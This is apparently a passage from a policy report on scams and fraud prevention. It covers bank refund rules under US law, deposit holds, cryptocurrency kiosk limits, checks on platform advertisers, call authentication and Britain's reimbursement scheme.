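Companies would see more of the fraud if they shared information, but fear of breaking credit reporting or competition law discourages them. A telecom company also told committee staff that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined firms for sharing information. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that banks may use an existing program to share information about suspected fraud with each other. The committee wants similar guidance for phone and technology companies. Clearer rules wouldn't remove every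 delay, since one privacy agreement took more than six months to negotiate.

The sharpest disagreement is over refunds. Banks and the committee's Republicans argue that customers would be less careful if banks had to refund payments the customers made themselves. They also expect some customers to conspire with criminals and split the refund. The second risk is more serious than the first, because someone who believes an investment is real, as most of the victims reached by Operation Level Up did, has no reason to think about a refund. Winters proposes that the sending and receiving banks share liability.

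None of the Republicans' 16 recommendations would require such refunds. The recommendations include more freedom for banks to delay suspicious deposits, checks on advertisers, and a national education campaign modeled on "Smokey Bear", the long-running campaign against forest fires. The committee's complaint about current campaigns is fair, since a consumer may meet four of them, each with its own slogan and probably its own place to report. In a survey the committee cites, 58% said being unsure where to report was a reason for not reporting.

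A single campaign repeated for years would fit the evidence on reminders better than scattered announcements do. The committee also wants the campaign's effects measured, which matters more than the slogan. Counting how many people recognize a mascot would not show whether the campaign reduced losses.

### What US law requires

Whether a bank must refund an electronic payment depends mainly on who made it. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its main rule, Regulation E, protect consumers when someone else moves their money without permission. A customer who reports the loss within two business days of learning about it is liable for at most $50. The limit is $500 for reports within 60 days, and after that the customer may be liable for the full loss. The bank can't increase these amounts even if the customer was careless.

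A bank has no legal duty to refund money that a scammer persuades a customer to send. Suppose a fake bank employee gets a customer to read out a login code, then uses it to transfer $5,000. The customer has a strong claim to a refund. If the caller instead persuades the customer to move the $5,000 to a "safe" account, the customer has no such claim. These consumer protections don't cover companies, which make up most victims of business email compromise.

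Another rule, Regulation CC, limits how long the receiving bank can hold a deposit. Banks must generally make an incoming wire available by the next business day, and the exceptions that allow longer holds apply only to checks. Congress wrote the underlying law to stop banks from holding customers' money too long, at a time when payment delays were a bigger problem than scams that move money quickly.

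A 2019 law requires phone companies to authenticate calls. Social media companies and other platforms face little or no liability for scams on their services, according to the committee. The bills to change that were still proposals in July 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Measures that don't need a suspicious victim

| Measure | US law in July 2026 | What it could prevent | Main gap or cost |
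|---|---|---|---|
| Holds on suspicious deposits | Longer holds for checks only | Scammers emptying the receiving account | Delays honest payments |
| Limits on cryptocurrency kiosks | Limits in some states | Large cash losses in one day | Victims can use several machines |
| Checks on advertisers | Little or no liability for platforms | Fake investment ads | Misses private messages |
| Call authentication | Required | Calls that display a false number | Misses messaging apps and scammers' own numbers |
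| Refunds for payments the victim made | Not required | Victims bearing the whole loss | Costs banks money and invites false claims |

Holds have unusually broad support. The STOP Payments Fraud Act would let banks delay access to incoming wires when they suspect fraud, and the House committee approved it 51 to 0. Winters also supports it but wants account holders to get a decision by the end of the next business day. Without a deadline, an honest person could miss a rent payment while the bank investigates.

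Screening payments for scams could cause many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 payments goes to a scammer, and a bank's software catches 80% of those while wrongly stopping 0.5% of the others. It would delay about 60 honest payments for every scam it caught. That may be worthwhile for a $50,000 wire but not for a $20 payment to a friend, so the bank should consider a payment's size when deciding whether to stop it.

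Payment companies can also intervene before the money leaves. Cash App's owner, Block, says its "Confirmed Scam Rate" fell by nearly 70% between December 2024 and May 2025 as it adjusted its warnings and blocks. This is the most impressive result in the committee's report, but the company measured it itself, without a comparison group. Some scammers may have directed victims to another app instead.

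Delaying a payment won't by itself change the mind of a customer who believes in a fake investment. The bank would need to use the delay to investigate the recipient or have a trained employee talk to the customer.

Daily limits on cryptocurrency kiosks can slow losses without anyone having to judge whether the customer's story is true. Since 2024, California has barred a kiosk operator from accepting more than $1,000 a day from one customer. At that rate, it would take 42 days to lose the average older kiosk victim's $41,600 through one operator, which gives the family and the bank time to notice. Scammers can shorten this by sending the victim to several operators. Kiosks account for less than 2% of all losses reported to the FBI, so even preventing every kiosk loss would reduce the total only slightly.

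Checks on advertisers could prevent much larger losses because they happen before the victim meets the scammer. Only 11% of the scam attempts people reported to the FTC in 2025 started on social media, but 72% of those led to a loss, for a total of more than $2 billion. The proposed SCAM Act would penalize platforms that facilitate fraudulent ads.

Platforms make money from these ads until they remove them. According to internal documents obtained by Reuters, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive. The company reportedly banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Winters adds that Meta charged some likely scammers higher prices instead of blocking them. The Consumer Federation of America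 is suing Meta over scam ads, so the federation's account isn't neutral.

Meta aims to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%. It opposes verifying every advertiser because some small, local ones pose little risk. But the unverified 10% would be as large as the share of revenue that Meta's own documents linked to scams and banned goods. A better target would be the number of users who see a scam ad, or the money they lose.

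Call authentication is already widespread, though smaller phone companies have been slower to adopt it. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature, which the recipient's company checks to see whether the displayed number is genuine. This works against scammers who fake a bank's number. It doesn't show whether the caller is honest or the voice is real, and it doesn't cover calls made through apps such as WhatsApp.

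Phone companies also flag or block about 45 billion scam calls a year, and in 2024 they blocked 55 billion spam and scam texts. These figures count attempts, most of which would have fooled nobody, so they don't measure how much money the blocking saved.

Britain has gone furthest on refunds. Since October 2024, its payment companies have had to reimburse most consumers whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies each pay half, which gives the receiving company a reason to close accounts that scammers use. Companies can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, although the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers.

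The British rule would leave a large gap in the United States, where most AI-related losses involve cryptocurrency. It doesn't cover a customer who moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends the coins to a scammer. To protect those victims, Congress would have to make exchanges share the liability.
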